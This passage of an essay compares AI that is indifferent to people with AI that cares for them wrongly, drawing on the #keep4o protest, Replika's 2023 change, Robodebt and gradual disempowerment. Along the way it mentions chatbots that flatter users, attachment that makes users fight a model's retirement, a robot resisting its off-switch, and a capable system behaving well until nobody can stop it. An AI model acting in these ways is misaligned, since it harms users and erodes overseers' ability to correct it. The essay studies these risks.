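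Users protested at once under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, in a post with 10,000 upvotes.

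A day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. By 12 August it was available to all of them, and he said the company would give "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI took about as long to undo the removal as it had to undo the April update.

OpenAI (2026) tried again to retire GPT-4o, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had used feedback from GPT-4o users to improve the personality of newer models and to let people adjust their warmth. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, but with hundreds of millions of users that could be several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates demand, because only paying users had access to the restored model.

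This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model remained available through the API, its service for software developers. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the most recent version from the API four days later and left an older one, from November 2024, available.

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement, and only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. In posts that included a reason for keeping the model, users mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship 37% of the time and said nothing else was as good 28% of the time. But the posts came from 6,270 accounts, and people who had happily moved to another model had little reason to use the hashtag, so the posts represent a small and committed group.

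Some of the protesters had lost a tool that their work depended on, and others may have been better off with GPT-4o than without it. But people might protest similarly if a company withdrew a model that was harming them, so the strength of a protest is weak evidence that the model was good for its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Users may resist a shutdown even when the chatbot aims only for a high rating on its next reply and so has no reason to resist.

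Users gave potentially disempowering chats a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company that trains later models on such ratings may restore some of the behaviour it has just removed. People who received false debt notices, by contrast, had no reason to approve of them.

How a company withdraws a model may affect how users respond. Lai found that 52% of posts with words such as "forced" also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such words, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the anger was about having no choice.

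### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Withdrawing a product can also hurt the people who depend on it. Replika's maker advertises the app as "the AI companion who cares", and about half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the company changed the app.

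On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, including adults. Companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject". Users wrote about rejection and heartbreak, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

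*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% of the forum's posts before the change to 0.65% after it. That is a fivefold increase, but still only about one post in 150. Distressed people may also have posted more than others, so these figures don't show what share of users suffered.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Reddit posts expressed more sadness and loss after Replika's change than after OpenAI's switch to GPT-5. In a survey it also describes, Replika users who imagined losing various things did not expect to be much more disappointed by losing their companion than by losing a favourite app or car. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and only a beloved pet ranked higher.

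De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 users about their relationships and found that they felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. The users volunteered through Replika forums and were probably more attached than most. The researchers argue that people grieve because they feel they have lost the original companion, so letting them restore it should reduce the harm. Restoring it would help if the change had been a mistake, but it would bring the problem back if the companion itself was bad for them.

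The Italian authority was trying to protect children, but the company's response hurt adults who had not asked for protection. Better age checks alone might have addressed the concern with less harm. Even if a companion is harming an adult, a gradual change with some warning would probably be kinder than a sudden rejection.

### Leaving a chatbot and leaving a tax office

Indifference can be harder to undo when the people it hurts have nowhere else to go. Dutch parents couldn't choose another tax authority, whereas a ChatGPT user who dislikes flattery can change the settings or switch to a competitor, as some of the Reddit users did. If the company decides its model is too flattering, it can restore an older version in about a day.

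The paying customers who defended GPT-4o got it back in five days. Robodebt's victims, who had received welfare benefits, waited years for the scheme to end, even though some had won their appeals. The important difference may be the power of the people affected, since a company can ignore users who can't easily leave, and a government can respond quickly to people whose votes it needs.

Customer pressure mainly helps correct failures that customers dislike. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back under pressure from customers who missed it. If customers had been enjoying a chatbot that gave them bad advice, the same pressure would have delayed the correction.

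Harm from indifferent administration can be easier to compensate than harm from flattery, even when the administration takes years to stop and a company removes the flattery in a week. Robodebt left records of who had paid and how much, so the government could eventually calculate refunds, although a refund can't undo a suicide or give a child back the years spent in a family under that kind of pressure. No such list exists of people who fell out with a sister after a chatbot's flattering reply, so the company may never find out whom it harmed. Those people may not blame the chatbot, and if they do, they may have to prove in court that they wouldn't have fallen out without it.

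### What changes with more capable systems

If an indifferent superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. People kept alive by a superintelligence with a wrong idea of their welfare might still be able to correct its error. That is a large advantage for misdirected care, but only if people keep a real chance of changing the system.

People can be effectively locked into a failure long before correcting it becomes impossible. Suppose the survivors have a 10% chance each year of correcting it. The probability that they fail for 50 years in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so they will almost certainly succeed eventually. Now suppose the system becomes more entrenched and their chance halves every year, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on. The probability that they ever succeed is then only about 19%, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the first two years.

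People could become less able to correct a system with misdirected care because it resists them, like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game, or less likely to try because they no longer want to. The #keep4o campaign shows how attached some people became to a chatbot within about 15 months, and people who grew up with a far more capable companion might find it hard to imagine life without it. An indifferent AI that kept people as tools would not win their affection like this, but they might have no more power to stop it than to stop a caring one.

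Greater capability could also help people, because a corrigible system that understood its own mistakes could point them out and would let people fix them. Jiang and colleagues found that more capable models flattered less, but found no clear link between a model's capability and how easily detectors caught its flattery.

Developers may also get better warnings of indifference while systems are still weak. When an agent deletes someone's files, the failure is obvious, and the company can try to prevent it in the next model. Flattery pleases users, so a company has to look for it deliberately. But early warnings help only if stronger systems fail in similar ways, and a capable system with a goal unrelated to human welfare might behave well until nobody could stop it.

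### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose the ability to correct AI systems without any of those systems seizing power, as Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, AI outcompetes people at more and more of the work that keeps the economy and culture going. As people become less central to these institutions, they become less able to keep them in line with human values. For example, a government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from automated companies, it would have less reason to do so.

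This route doesn't clearly belong to either kind of failure. Each assistant might serve its own user well while the economy as a whole became indifferent to people. Sharma and colleagues expect an intermediate stage in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. These teams could win by being faster or more capable, even if their work reflected human values less well.

Sharma and colleagues also point out that this could happen whether or not AI distorts anyone's beliefs. Noticing the problem might therefore not be enough. A newspaper editor might dislike publishing AI-written articles but do it anyway, because competitors that published them could charge less.

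One objection is that people can keep political power without doing economically useful work. Pensioners vote and own property, and governments spend heavily on them. But today's pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and those workers expect pensions of their own. It is less clear whether people would keep political power if almost nobody worked.

Another objection is that societies can restrict profitable practices. Many countries banned child labour although employers benefited from it, and they could similarly require human control over important institutions. AI advisers might help by warning people early and making it easier to agree on rules. This would work better if the advisers were honest and if governments acted while they still depended on their citizens.

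Slow changes are also hard to interpret when people do look for them. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because new Claude models came out at about that time, users became more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people started giving ratings.
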